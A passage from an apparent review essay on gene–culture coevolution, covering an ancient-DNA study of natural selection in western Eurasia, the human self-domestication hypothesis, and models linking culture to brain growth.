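*p* is the allele's frequency in the population where a person lived, and α is a constant for that allele. The term *g* takes similar values for people with similar DNA, so it absorbs the effects of shared ancestry. Time, *t*, is measured in steps of two generations, or 58 years. If the equation fits significantly better with a nonzero *s* than with *s* = 0, the allele has a consistent trend that ancestry doesn't explain.

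Suppose an allele was common among steppe herders. Its frequency in central Europe would have jumped when the herders arrived, but *g* would account for that jump, because people with a lot of herder ancestry resemble one another across the whole genome. If the allele then kept becoming more common among people with the same mix of ancestors, *s* would account for that increase.

Without this correction, for example, the polygenic score for height seems to change over time (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but after correction there is no good evidence of any change (p = 0.21). Gusev points out that several earlier claims of selection on polygenic traits failed for this reason.

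The raw test still gave too many positive results, so Akbari and colleagues set a stricter threshold by checking how many of the variants were associated with at least one of 452 traits in UK Biobank. The stronger the evidence of selection, the more often variants had such an association, until the rate levelled off at about five times that of random variants. If many of the remaining variants had been false positives, removing more of them should have raised the rate further. The plateau doesn't prove that no false positives remain, but simulations without directional selection never produced this pattern.

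Akbari and colleagues also considered two other kinds of selection that might imitate a trend. Selection against extreme values of a trait can slowly remove alleles even when the average isn't changing, but for an allele of typical effect this takes 10,000 generations or more, and the ancient genomes cover only a few hundred. Selection against harmful mutations can also make neighbouring alleles rarer, but such a trend lasts only about 10–20 generations. Gusev and the geneticist Graham Coop commented online on the 2024 draft, and Akbari and colleagues thank both for helping to improve it.

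### Hundreds of selected alleles, but little of the total change

The scan found 479 independent places in the genome where the probability of directional selection exceeds 99%. The largest previous count from a single study was 21. Among the 410 outside the HLA region, a cluster of immune genes, the median selection coefficient (*s*) is 0.86%, enough to raise an allele's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years.

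With a looser threshold, at which half the results are probably false, the count outside the HLA region rises to 7,689, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks notes that this would be about one-sixth of protein-coding genes, close to the 2007 estimate of one in seven. The two estimates are hard to compare, though, because the older one covered 40,000 years, several continents and only new mutations.

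One of the strongest cases is an allele of *HLA-DQB1*, a gene that helps the immune system recognise microbes. The allele has an *s* of 4.4% and rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% in the past 4,000 years. People with two copies are 19 times as likely to have coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat, barley or rye damages the gut. The allele nevertheless spread among people who had grown wheat for thousands of years. Akbari and colleagues suspect that it protected against some infection, and its late rise suggests that the infection was not mainly a product of the first farming.

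Dates can also rule out an older explanation. The *CCR5-Δ32* allele, which protects people with two copies against HIV, rose in frequency from about 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. Medieval plague came too late to have caused this rise, but earlier plague might have, since the bacteria have been in the region for about 5,000 years.

Earlier scans had reported 38 regions under selection outside HLA, but only 18 passed the new test. Migration seems to have produced most of the other signals.

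Although many alleles have been selected, directional selection accounts for only 2.16% of the change in allele frequencies. The rest comes from migration, drift and fluctuating selection. Frequencies have changed so much, at so many positions, that 2% of the change is enough for thousands of cases of selection. Gusev seems to have been wrong about the iceberg, but he was right that selection explains little of the overall change in Europeans' DNA.

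### Faster selection, or selection that keeps changing

Geneticists find only a handful of positions in the genome where populations differ completely. There would be many more if selection this strong had acted steadily on so many alleles for tens of thousands of years. An allele with the median selection coefficient would go from 1% to about 94% in 50,000 years.

Hawks thinks the new results confirm that selection accelerated. But Akbari and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that selection on particular alleles changed over time, and they give direct examples. A *TYK2* allele that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose from near zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. The main genetic risk factor for multiple sclerosis rose to about 16% by 2,000 years ago and has since declined. Akbari and colleagues chose the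 turning points by eye, which makes a reversal easier to find, but the changes in frequency are large. Different infections could have favoured and then disfavoured the same allele.

Their main test assumes that *s* is constant, so it tends to miss alleles for which selection changed over time, as Hawks points out. The 479 cases are therefore probably an undercount, biased toward selection pressures that lasted.

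There is also evidence that selection accelerated. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on alleles that affect immunity, the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than in earlier periods. The earlier period includes the Neolithic, when people in the region were already farming, although they describe it as before farming. The comparison therefore shows that selection intensified well after farming began, but not how much the start of farming changed selection. Selection may have both accelerated and fluctuated, and one would expect both if culture kept changing people's surroundings.

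### Immune alleles compared with alleles for the mind

Akbari and colleagues compared kinds of traits by calculating an enrichment for each. If the selected variants make up 1% of all variants but account for 5% of the genetic variation in a trait, the enrichment is 5. A value of 1 means the selected variants matter no more to the trait than other variants do. The last column compares the Bronze Age with the Mesolithic and Neolithic, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

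| Kind of trait | Enrichment (95% interval) | Increase in selection in the Bronze Age, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Blood, immunity and inflammation | 5.68 (3.12–8.24) | 3.96 |
| Heart and metabolism | 2.07 (1.27–2.87) | 3.58 |
| Life history and reproduction | 1.89 (0.92–2.86) | 2.54 |
| Behaviour | 1.23 (0.99–1.46) | 1.96 |
| Mental and nervous conditions | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) | −0.61 |

On this evidence, culture seems to have changed selection on the body's defences much more than on the mind. But polygenic scores don't show the same pattern. Akbari and colleagues tested scores from 563 association studies, leaving out the HLA region, and 44 showed a significant trend by all three of their methods. The next table gives some of the largest or most debated shifts, in standard deviations of the score among modern people.

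| Score, based on associations in people today | Change over 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Performance on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

Both results can be true because the two tests detect different things. The enrichment test counts only alleles selected strongly enough to stand out individually. Far more alleles affect the brain than a trait like skin colour, and each typically has a tiny effect, so selection on a mental trait barely changes the frequency of any one of them.

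If a trait again has 10,000 positions of equal effect, each with two equally common alleles, raising the score by 0.74 standard deviations would require each helpful allele to go from 50% to only 50.26%. Over 10,000 years, that takes an *s* of about 0.006%. The scan typically measures *s* to within about 0.17%, so it could not detect selection on any one of these alleles. But the score adds up thousands of slight changes in the same direction, and their sum can be large enough to detect.

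Akbari and colleagues tested how many positions in the genome each trend depended on by removing the most influential ones, one at a time, until the trend was no longer significant. For skin colour they had to remove 79, and a single gene, *SLC45A2*, accounted for about half of the shift. They had to remove 825 for schizophrenia, and between 449 and 1,056 for the test performance, income and schooling scores.

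### What the behavioural scores can and can't show

Poorly corrected ancestry could have biased the schooling score, because small errors in thousands of estimates can add up. Akbari and colleagues recalculated the score with effects estimated in East Asians, which ancestry differences within Europe can't have distorted. The score still rose significantly, which is good evidence that selection changed the frequencies of these alleles.

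It is weaker evidence that the alleles affect learning. Parents' genes can influence a child's schooling through the home they provide, in East Asia as in Europe. Family studies can separate this effect from that of the child's own genes by comparing the alleles that parents passed on with those they didn't. When the schooling score was based on estimates from such studies, it again rose by all three methods, but the evidence was modest, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.029. Akbari and colleagues tested 34 traits in this way, so chance could easily produce one result like that. The family studies were much smaller, though, and could have missed a real effect.

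Even if the alleles affect the mind today, nobody knows how they affected people who never took a test or earned a salary. Hawks adds that most variants in a score are only markers that tend to occur near the alleles that have the effect, and in ancient populations the same markers may have occurred near different alleles.

The schooling score may also have risen as a by-product of selection on body fat, because the alleles associated with more schooling overlap heavily with those associated with less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes. The body fat score fell by 1.04, so the genetic correlation between the two traits would have to be about −0.6 to explain the schooling score's whole rise of 0.63. A weaker correlation would explain part of it. The score for brain volume, which is modestly correlated with schooling, showed no significant trend. Akbari and colleagues could not tell whether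 selection favoured the part of the schooling score linked to cognitive skills or the part linked to other qualities, because both rose.

A rise of one standard deviation in a score also predicts a rise of less than one standard deviation in the trait, because scores predict traits poorly. If a score accounted for 10% of the variance in test performance, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in performance, assuming the alleles always had the effects they have now.

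Gould's claim that people built civilisation with an unchanged brain is probably not quite right, at least for western Eurasia, because alleles that now affect the brain did change in frequency. But the change was slow. The score for test performance would have risen by only about 0.2 standard deviations in the 2,500 years that complex societies typically took to develop. Most of the shift happened before 2,000 years ago. The trend then faded towards zero, and in twentieth-century Iceland selection favoured lower schooling scores. Genetic change of this kind can't account for the growth of science and industry. It is still unclear whether it helped with anything earlier, such as farming or town life.

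### Why the results don't rank populations

Akbari and colleagues followed one region through time, so a rise in a polygenic score there doesn't show that the score rose less elsewhere. Scores based on data from Europeans also don't allow fair comparisons between living populations with different ancestry. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results don't mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

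The study undermines the idea that natural selection had stopped acting on people, but it didn't measure differences in ability between populations and gives no reason to expect them. Some readers have nevertheless used it in arguments about race. Quillette (2026) presented it as complicating the assumption that differences between populations are mostly superficial.

The first comparable evidence from elsewhere suggests a good deal of similarity. Barton, Rohland and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from eastern Eurasia. They found 40 selected regions, again with a strong effect on immunity, the heart and metabolism. The smaller sample probably explains much of the gap between this count and the 479 regions found in the west. Trends in individual alleles and in polygenic scores were highly correlated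 between east and west. Both studies come from the same laboratory, so a flaw in the method could affect both, but the eastern and western populations did not share most of their migrations.

Africa remains the largest gap in the evidence because little ancient DNA survives there. Hawks points out that the 2007 study found that strong selection occurred somewhat earlier there than in the other regions.

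### The missing link to particular practices

The scan's equation includes dates and ancestry but not diet, population density or whether people kept animals. Akbari and colleagues suggest that new diets, larger populations and closer contact with livestock strengthened selection in the Bronze Age. These changes happened in the same broad period, and the scan can't separate their effects.

The explanations for particular traits are equally tentative. Light skin helps the body make vitamin D where sunlight is weak, and early farmers got little vitamin D from their food, so farming may have favoured light skin. But Barton and colleagues find that most of the lightening in East Asia happened before farming, which shows that farming wasn't necessary for it. Farming could still explain the lightening in the west, since East Asians may already have been light enough when their diet changed.

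The decline in the body fat score fits the old thrifty-gene hypothesis that alleles for storing fat helped hunter-gatherers survive lean periods but became harmful once people produced their own food. Yet the skeletons of early farmers show signs of poor nutrition. Akbari and colleagues reply that famines may have been too rare for the benefits of extra fat to outweigh its harms. That is possible, but the hypothesis is then compatible with both good and bad nutrition among farmers, which makes it hard to test.

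Some alleles may have spread without being useful. Hawks argues that the people who left the most descendants were often those who chose to stay in growing societies, keep herds and tolerate new foods, and that any alleles slightly associated with those choices spread too. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's model of a skill passed from parent to child shows how this can happen. The same process might apply to the income score, if prosperous families raised more children and passed on both their land and their alleles, but nobody has tested this.

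To identify the practices responsible, researchers would need to compare people of similar ancestry who lived at about the same time but in different ways, as Kerdoncuff and colleagues did with South Asian herders and their neighbours. Outside researchers can't yet do this with the new data, because for 9,426 of the newly sequenced people, Akbari and colleagues released only the DNA, an estimated date and one of five broad regions. Archaeologists will publish the details of the graves and sites separately.

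## Whether social norms selected for a tamer human temperament

Fights between two individuals were 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos in a comparison cited in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021). The self-domestication hypothesis, so named because no other species bred humans, attributes this difference to natural selection against reactive aggression, the impulsive kind that follows a threat or an insult. Proactive aggression, which is planned, need not have declined. The calmer temperament is also supposed to have brought shorter faces, smaller teeth and a longer youth as by-products, as it may have in dogs.

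If social rules caused this selection, culture changed what people are inclined to do as well as what they can digest. But the proposed change began about 300,000 years ago, and the ancient DNA studied by Akbari and colleagues goes back only 18,000 years. The evidence therefore comes mostly from skulls, other animals and laboratory cells.

### What could have selected against violent men

In most primates that live in groups with several males, the alpha male wins his rank by fighting and tends to father the most offspring. Any version of the hypothesis has to explain why fighting stopped bringing human males this advantage. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that weaker men formed alliances and killed the bullies. Wrangham adds that they needed language to kill safely, because they had to agree on a victim, a time and a place. Observers have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers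 on every inhabited continent, and aggressive bullies are common victims. Often the group chooses one of the victim's relatives to ambush him.

Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, but without the same result. Wrangham examined 13 such attacks. The alpha male was an attacker in six and a victim in only three, and the male who led the gang always held the top rank afterwards. The attacks mostly grew out of fights already under way and seem to have rewarded bullies.

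Even rare executions could have had a large effect. If the most aggressive 1% of men in each generation were executed before having children, and reactive aggression had a heritability of 0.4, then by the breeder's equation average aggressiveness would fall by one standard deviation in about 190 generations, or 5,200 years. If only the most aggressive man in 1,000 were executed, it would take about 42,000 years. Both periods are short compared with 300,000 years, though bullies who escaped might have had enough extra children to cancel the effect. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that nobody can calculate how often executions happened.

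Boehm's account extends beyond bullies, because an alliance that can kill the strongest man can kill anyone. Being known as selfish or a troublemaker therefore also becomes dangerous. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly describes communities that domesticated their members through escalating punishments, with execution as the last resort. In 2011, Maciej Chudek and Henrich argued that living under norms (shared rules that people enforce on one another) favoured an inherited "norm psychology", a tendency to expect rules to exist, learn them easily and feel bad about breaking them. Punishments short of death could also contribute to this selection, since someone who loses allies or a chance to marry may leave fewer children.

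Brian Hare, who studies animal cognition, puts more weight on the benefits of friendliness. He argues that sociable people did better because they cooperated more, and that women may have preferred less aggressive men. Wrangham objects that a violent male can take other people's food and force females to mate, as male chimpanzees and baboons do, so friendliness would be an advantage only once others could restrain him. Wrangham seems right about how the process began, but Hare's mechanism could have strengthened it later.

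| Version | What made aggression costly | Role of culture | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrangham | Planned killing of violent men | Language, and agreement that the victim should die | Nobody knows how common executions were |
| Boehm, Henrich and Chudek | Punishment for breaking rules | The rules themselves cause the selection | No direct evidence of such rules 300,000 years ago |
| Hare | Losing mates and partners | Not essential | Violent males can use force |

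The self-domestication hypothesis could be true without being a case of gene–culture coevolution. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development*, a 2026 paper that accepts the hypothesis, lists causes such as a worsening climate, new ways of foraging and shared childcare, none of which depends on norms.

### From tameness to the shape of the face

Charles Darwin noticed that domesticated mammals share traits that seem unrelated to tameness, such as white patches and floppy ears. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that these traits come from a single group of embryonic cells, the neural crest.

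These cells form along the back of the early embryo, then migrate and develop into many different tissues. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, list pigment cells, the bones and muscles of the face, and hormone-producing cells in the adrenal glands, which help to drive the response to danger. The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. People breed from the calmest animals, which tend to have less active adrenal glands.
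2. Some of these animals are calm because they inherited variants that produce fewer neural crest cells or make the cells migrate more slowly.
3. The same shortage leaves patches of skin without pigment, and makes jaws and teeth smaller.

If the explanation also holds for humans, killing violent men would have made later faces smaller, even if nobody benefited from a small face.

Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019), in *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, tested part of this idea using Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which people lack one copy of about 28 neighbouring genes. People with the syndrome tend to be unusually friendly and to have small jaws and short, upturned noses. Niego and Benítez-Burraco (2019) describe them as "hyper-domesticated" in *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*. People with an extra copy of the region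 tend to differ in the opposite direction, in both face and sociability. One gene in the region, *BAZ1B*, helps control the activity of other genes.

The team turned cells from patients and unaffected people into neural crest cells, then reduced the activity of *BAZ1B* by about 40% or 70%. The activity of 448 other genes changed with it, including genes that affect the shape of the face. New neural crest cells also formed slightly more slowly. To measure migration, the team left a gap in a layer of cells and timed how fast they filled it. With less *BAZ1B* activity, cells with the extra copy of the region filled the gap more slowly, but cells from people with Williams syndrome filled it faster.

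Zanella and colleagues then compared these genes with DNA changes that nearly all living people share but that Neanderthals and their extinct relatives, the Denisovans, lacked. The overlap was clearest for genes with many such changes in their regulatory regions, which control when and how strongly genes are active. Zanella and colleagues called this the first empirical validation of the self-domestication hypothesis.

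That goes too far. The experiments give good evidence that *BAZ1B* affects the cells that build the face. Mice with a mutated version also have skulls that resemble the head shape in Williams syndrome, according to *A genome-wide screen for modifiers of transgene variegation*. But Zanella and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, and the friendliness may come from another gene in the region, such as *GTF2I*, whose variants are linked to sociability in dogs. Wrangham describes the study as showing that neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly in modern humans than they would have in Neanderthals. But the team had no Neanderthal cells, and reducing *BAZ1B* activity did not always slow migration.

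The comparison with domesticated animals is also suggestive but weak. Zanella and colleagues drew on earlier work that found more overlap than expected by chance between genes selected in modern humans and genes selected in dogs, cats, cattle or horses. The blog post *The human extended phenotype* points out that such comparisons rest on very few ancient genomes. An overlap doesn't show that selection favoured the same trait in each species, because one gene often has several effects.

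### Doubts about the foxes and the syndrome

The best-known evidence that tameness causes the other traits of domesticated animals comes from an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Russia in the 1950s. He bred silver foxes that showed little fear when someone put a hand into their cage. Within ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention, and some had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches.

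Belyaev started with 130 foxes from Soviet fur farms, although people often describe them as wild foxes that became tame. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced their ancestors to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes on those farms, and breeders had deliberately selected for white markings. Most of the supposed by-products therefore existed before Belyaev's experiment, and some remained rare after it.

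| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues argue that a by-product of selection for tameness should appear or spread when that selection begins, be more common in the selected population, and be most common in its tamest members. They found no trait that met all three conditions in any species they examined. They also compared ten published descriptions of the domestication syndrome and found no trait that appeared in all ten.

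Other researchers replied that these conditions are too strict. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that the conditions exclude features found in nearly all domesticated animals. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment that began with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness also changed the animals' physiology and brain chemistry. But Lord and colleagues point to a genetic study of rats bred for tameness, which found that white spotting was not inherited together with tameness.

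The Canadian origin of the foxes doesn't explain why white patches became 12 times as common in the tame group, because the unselected foxes came from the same stock. Drift could explain it, since both groups were small. The experiment shows that selection can change a mammal's temperament very quickly when the population already varies. This result matters much more to the self-domestication hypothesis than whether tame animals develop floppy ears.

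The syndrome could also be real but have another cause. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that captivity changes which animals get to breed. For example, males no longer need to fight for mates, so selection stops favouring large, heavily built ones. If so, a smaller face might reflect less fighting among males, but it would not be a by-product of tameness.

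### What skulls can show

Cieri, Churchill and colleagues (2014), in *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity*, found that brow ridges have become smaller and upper faces shorter since early *Homo sapiens*. They attribute this to less testosterone or a weaker response to it, which would also have made people more tolerant. Bones can't show which of the two occurred (Duke Today, 2014). The study included more than 1,400 skulls, but only 13 were more than 80,000 years old.

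Wrangham also cites studies linking narrower faces with less aggression in living men, but this link is doubtful. In 2017, Michal Kosinski found no meaningful relation between face width and self-reported behaviour among more than 137,000 people. Softer food could also explain smaller faces, as it did in the hyraxes raised on cooked food.

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested whether faces shrank under steady selection. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, then compared how well six models of evolution fitted the changes in shape. The main trend in the line leading to modern humans was towards flatter, more upright faces. For that trend, a model in which the face varied around a stable average got 57% of the statistical support, compared with 39% for random change and 4% for steady selection in one direction.

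This result weakens the inference that selection made the face smaller, but it doesn't directly test self-domestication. The analysis covered more than two million years and divided the human line into just six groups, three of them *Homo sapiens*, so it could easily have missed a period of strong selection within the last 300,000 years. In the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), Hubbe and Harvati also caution that the result doesn't make selection insignificant.

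### Dates and missing comparisons

The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have fairly short faces and small teeth. If executions caused these traits, people must have been able to plan them by then. But estimates for the origin of language range from early *Homo* to about 50,000 years ago. The dates for weapons don't match either. People had well-made spears by 400,000 years ago, while the first good evidence of arrows is less than 70,000 years old.

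McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, adds that faces kept shrinking, perhaps faster, after the last ice age, long after language began. He suggests that denser populations reduced competition for wives. Among the hunter-gatherer societies he analysed, each extra person per square kilometre was associated with a 74% lower rate of polygamous marriage. This is a reasonable alternative, but he measured marriage, not temperament or genes. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, cites genetic evidence that the human population was shrinking between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago, when McCall's explanation requires it to have become denser.

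Testing whether humans became tamer requires comparing them with a close relative that didn't. Neanderthals are the obvious choice, but their behaviour is hard to reconstruct. One study found skull injuries in about 5% of both Neanderthal and modern human specimens, which gives no sign that Neanderthals fought more. However, hunting also causes injuries, and modern humans' thinner skulls may break more easily.

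Hare, Wrangham and the psychologist Victoria Wobber proposed in 2012 that bonobos had domesticated themselves. Bonobos separated from chimpanzees between about 0.9 and 2.1 million years ago, and they have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than chimpanzees. With no gorillas competing for food south of the Congo River, females could spend more time together and unite against aggressive males.

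In 2024, Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported that male bonobos acted aggressively towards other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees did. The bonobos rarely attacked in groups and were less aggressive towards females, so the species may differ more in whom males attack, and how, than in how readily they attack. Even if bonobos did become tamer, they did so without humanlike language or norms. Their example would support the idea that selection can tame a wild ape, but not the idea that culture was needed to tame humans.

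### What a change in temperament would mean

If norms did change human temperament, they altered a trait that affects how culture spreads, because tolerance lets people live among strangers and learn from them. More tolerant groups could exchange more techniques and maintain more complicated rules, which would then strengthen selection for people able to follow them. This would be a full feedback loop between genes and culture, which nobody has clearly shown for lactase persistence, the trait that lets people get more from milk. Genes would also have responded in a trait that indirectly helps produce human capabilities.

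The evidence for this loop is weak. Children seem prepared to learn rules, and in experiments only humans give up a reward for the sake of equality. But children grow up surrounded by rules, and no one has identified an allele that spread because it helped people follow them. Wrangham, who is sympathetic to the general idea, knows of no documented case in which competition between groups with different customs led to genetic change.

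Norms can also make people more peaceful without changing their genes. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide rates in western Europe fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Even if authorities had executed the most aggressive 1% of men in every generation for 500 years, average temperament would have shifted by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of the decline in homicide must have come from changes in law, custom and living conditions, and the same could be true of much of the older difference in aggression between people and other apes.

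## Whether culture drove the growth of the human brain

A tamer temperament would have given people more chances to learn from one another, but they also needed brains able to hold what they learned. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, put brain volume at about 400–500 cm³ in the australopiths, the ancestors of our genus, and at 1,300–1,500 cm³ in Neanderthals and early modern humans. Most of the growth came in the last two million years. Many researchers think a feedback loop with culture produced it:

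1. Socially learned skills, such as making a cutting tool, help people survive and raise children.
2. Better learners pick up more of these skills, so selection favours alleles that improve learning.
3. A population of better learners loses fewer skills and adds more new ones.
4. The extra food helps pay for larger brains, and the larger stock of skills makes good learning more useful still.

If this is right, genes responded to culture in the very organ that produces human capabilities.

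The growth needs an explanation because an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a large head makes birth dangerous. The average pace of growth doesn't require unusually strong selection for larger brains, though Markov and Markov infer it. Growth of 900 cm³ in two million years is about 0.013 cm³ per generation. If the heritability of brain size was 0.5, the breeder's equation implies that parents' brains were on average only 0.025 cm³ larger than the average for their generation, which is about half a drop of water. The puzzle is why the benefits of larger brains kept outweighing the drawbacks for so long.

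### Several hypotheses with similar names

The biochemist Allan Wilson coined the term "cultural drive" in the 1980s. He argued that inventive animals that copy one another keep exposing themselves to new conditions, so their bodies evolve faster. Kevin Laland later applied the idea to the brain. In his version, selection favours animals that copy accurately and efficiently, and the traditions they build up strengthen that selection.

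Andrew Whiten and Carel van Schaik proposed the cultural intelligence hypothesis to explain the intelligence of great apes. It predicts that species with more opportunities to learn from others will also evolve to be better at solving problems alone, because the two use some of the same abilities. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues used the same name for a different claim, that humans evolved a special set of social skills for acquiring culture.

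*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes more broadly that brains evolved to store and manage useful information, whether animals work it out alone or learn it from others. A second hypothesis, derived from the same model, describes the conditions under which brain size and accumulated knowledge should grow rapidly together, as they seem to have done in humans.

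Any such loop is hard to start. A large brain for learning from others is worth having only if the others know a lot, which requires earlier generations to have been good learners. Stout and Hecht (2017) ask why only humans entered the loop if even small first steps bring rewards. Joseph Henrich, who calls this the start-up problem, suggests that living on the ground solved it. On the ground, our ancestors lived in larger groups because of predators, had their hands free, and could easily find tools that others had dropped. Lasting pair bonds and wider kinship ties then spread the burden of raising slow-growing children. Henrich admits that this account is speculative.

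### Simulating the loop

Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, for 200,000 generations, or about 5–6 million years. Individuals inherited a brain size, a tendency to copy others instead of learning alone, a tendency to copy adults other than their parent, and an ability to pick out knowledgeable adults. All four traits could mutate.

Each individual first learns from its parent or on its own. It may then learn again on its own, or copy another member of its parent's generation. Nobody can know more than their brain can hold. A tenth of the individuals then move to another group, and some die before reproducing. The chance of dying is:

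d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here b is brain size, a is the amount of knowledge, and λ is how much knowledge improves survival. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling that brain with knowledge cuts the risk to 9%. But an individual with a full brain of size 10 has only a 0.4% risk, so survival alone doesn't favour larger brains in this model. Larger brains can still spread because individuals who know more have more children and groups that know more can support more members.

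The team treated the result of each run as a species and compared the correlations across these simulated species with those in real primates.

| Correlation of brain size with | Simulated species that mostly copy | Simulated species that mostly learn alone | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.61 |
| Social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 (0.36 allowing for shared ancestry) |
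| Length of the juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |

Researchers already knew the primate figures, so a rough match with them is a weak test. A more distinctive prediction is that brain size and group size should be less closely related in animals that rarely copy others. Muthukrishna and colleagues say this fits carnivores and hoofed mammals, though few researchers have published data on such species.

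Most simulated species never developed cumulative culture, which the team defined as an average level of knowledge that an individual would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching alone. A take-off required four conditions:

- Copying had to be almost perfect if the ancestral population learned alone. If it already relied on copying, a fidelity of about 85% was enough.
- The ancestors had to be good at learning alone, so that there was something worth copying, but not so good that copying added little.
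- Knowledge had to improve survival considerably.
- Those who knew more could have only slightly more children than others. When the difference was large, selection quickly favoured large-brained individuals who learned alone, variation in the tendency to copy disappeared, and populations often died out.

The first two conditions help explain why cumulative culture is rare. Even when everyone started as a copier, those who learned alone soon took over, because nobody yet knew anything worth copying. Copying became an advantage only after these solo learners had built up some knowledge. Brains then shrank for a while, since copiers could get the same knowledge with smaller brains, and grew again once most of the population copied.

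The simulation shows that the loop can work, but its designers assumed that bigger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge raises fitness. They also fixed how accurately knowledge is copied and how much it helps individuals reproduce in each run, although teaching and marriage customs could change both.

Markov and Markov built a different model, in which groups compete for food and members compete for shares of it. Brains and culture again drove each other's growth, most readily when some skills helped the group and others helped only the individual. Hunting, toolmaking and deceiving rivals could all sustain this feedback, so the theory is compatible with many competing accounts of what large brains were for, which makes it more plausible but harder to test.

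### What comparisons among primates show

In *Social Intelligence, Innovation, and Enhanced Brain Size in Primates* (2002), Simon Reader and Kevin Laland counted published reports of primates inventing a behaviour (533), learning from others (445) and using tools (607). Species with more reports of each tended to have larger "executive" brain regions (the neocortex and striatum), even after they allowed for shared ancestry and for how much each species had been studied. The relationship with social learning was modest, with a correlation of 0.36, so brain size accounts for about 13% of the variation in reported social learning among species.

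Using larger databases and newer methods, Street, Navarrete and colleagues reported in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size* (2017) that species with more social learning had larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, as well as longer lives and larger groups. They then found an error in their body mass data, and in *Correction* (2019) they withdrew support for three of these relationships, those linking relative brain size to social learning, lifespan and group size. In the corrected analysis of 150 species, about 13% of the estimates for social learning and relative brain size went in the opposite direction, which is too many to rule out chance. Markov and Markov still cited the original result a year later.

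Some findings held up. Species with more social learning still tend to live longer, and species with relatively large brains still have longer juvenile periods. But when the team compared social learning directly with the juvenile period, the estimated relationship was negative, which does not fit well with the idea that a long childhood evolved as time for learning from others.

The correction didn't affect the link between social learning and absolute brain size, which may be a more relevant measure than brain size relative to body size. A gorilla has a larger brain than a capuchin monkey but a smaller one relative to its body, and nobody is sure which comparison better reflects intelligence. A study cited in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found that absolute brain size predicted self-control in mammals and birds, while relative size predicted it only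 weakly.

None of these correlations can show whether culture enlarged brains. Animals with larger brains might learn more from one another, or a rich diet might have allowed both larger brains and more social learning. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that brain size correlates with individual learning as well as social learning, so it is hard to isolate culture's share. The counts of social learning are also crude, because they include only behaviour that someone observed and thought worth publishing.

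Comparing close relatives avoids some of these problems. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in zoos. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. Whitehead and colleagues report that Sumatran orang-utans also have brains 2–10% larger than Bornean ones. This fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis, but the comparison covers only one pair of species, and Sumatran forests also provide more fruit, which might explain the differences.

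### Toddlers and apes

In 2007, Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orang-utans. Some tests covered the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of these right, and the orang-utans 59%. In the social tests, which included copying a solution and following a pointing finger, the children scored about 74% and both groups of apes about 35%.

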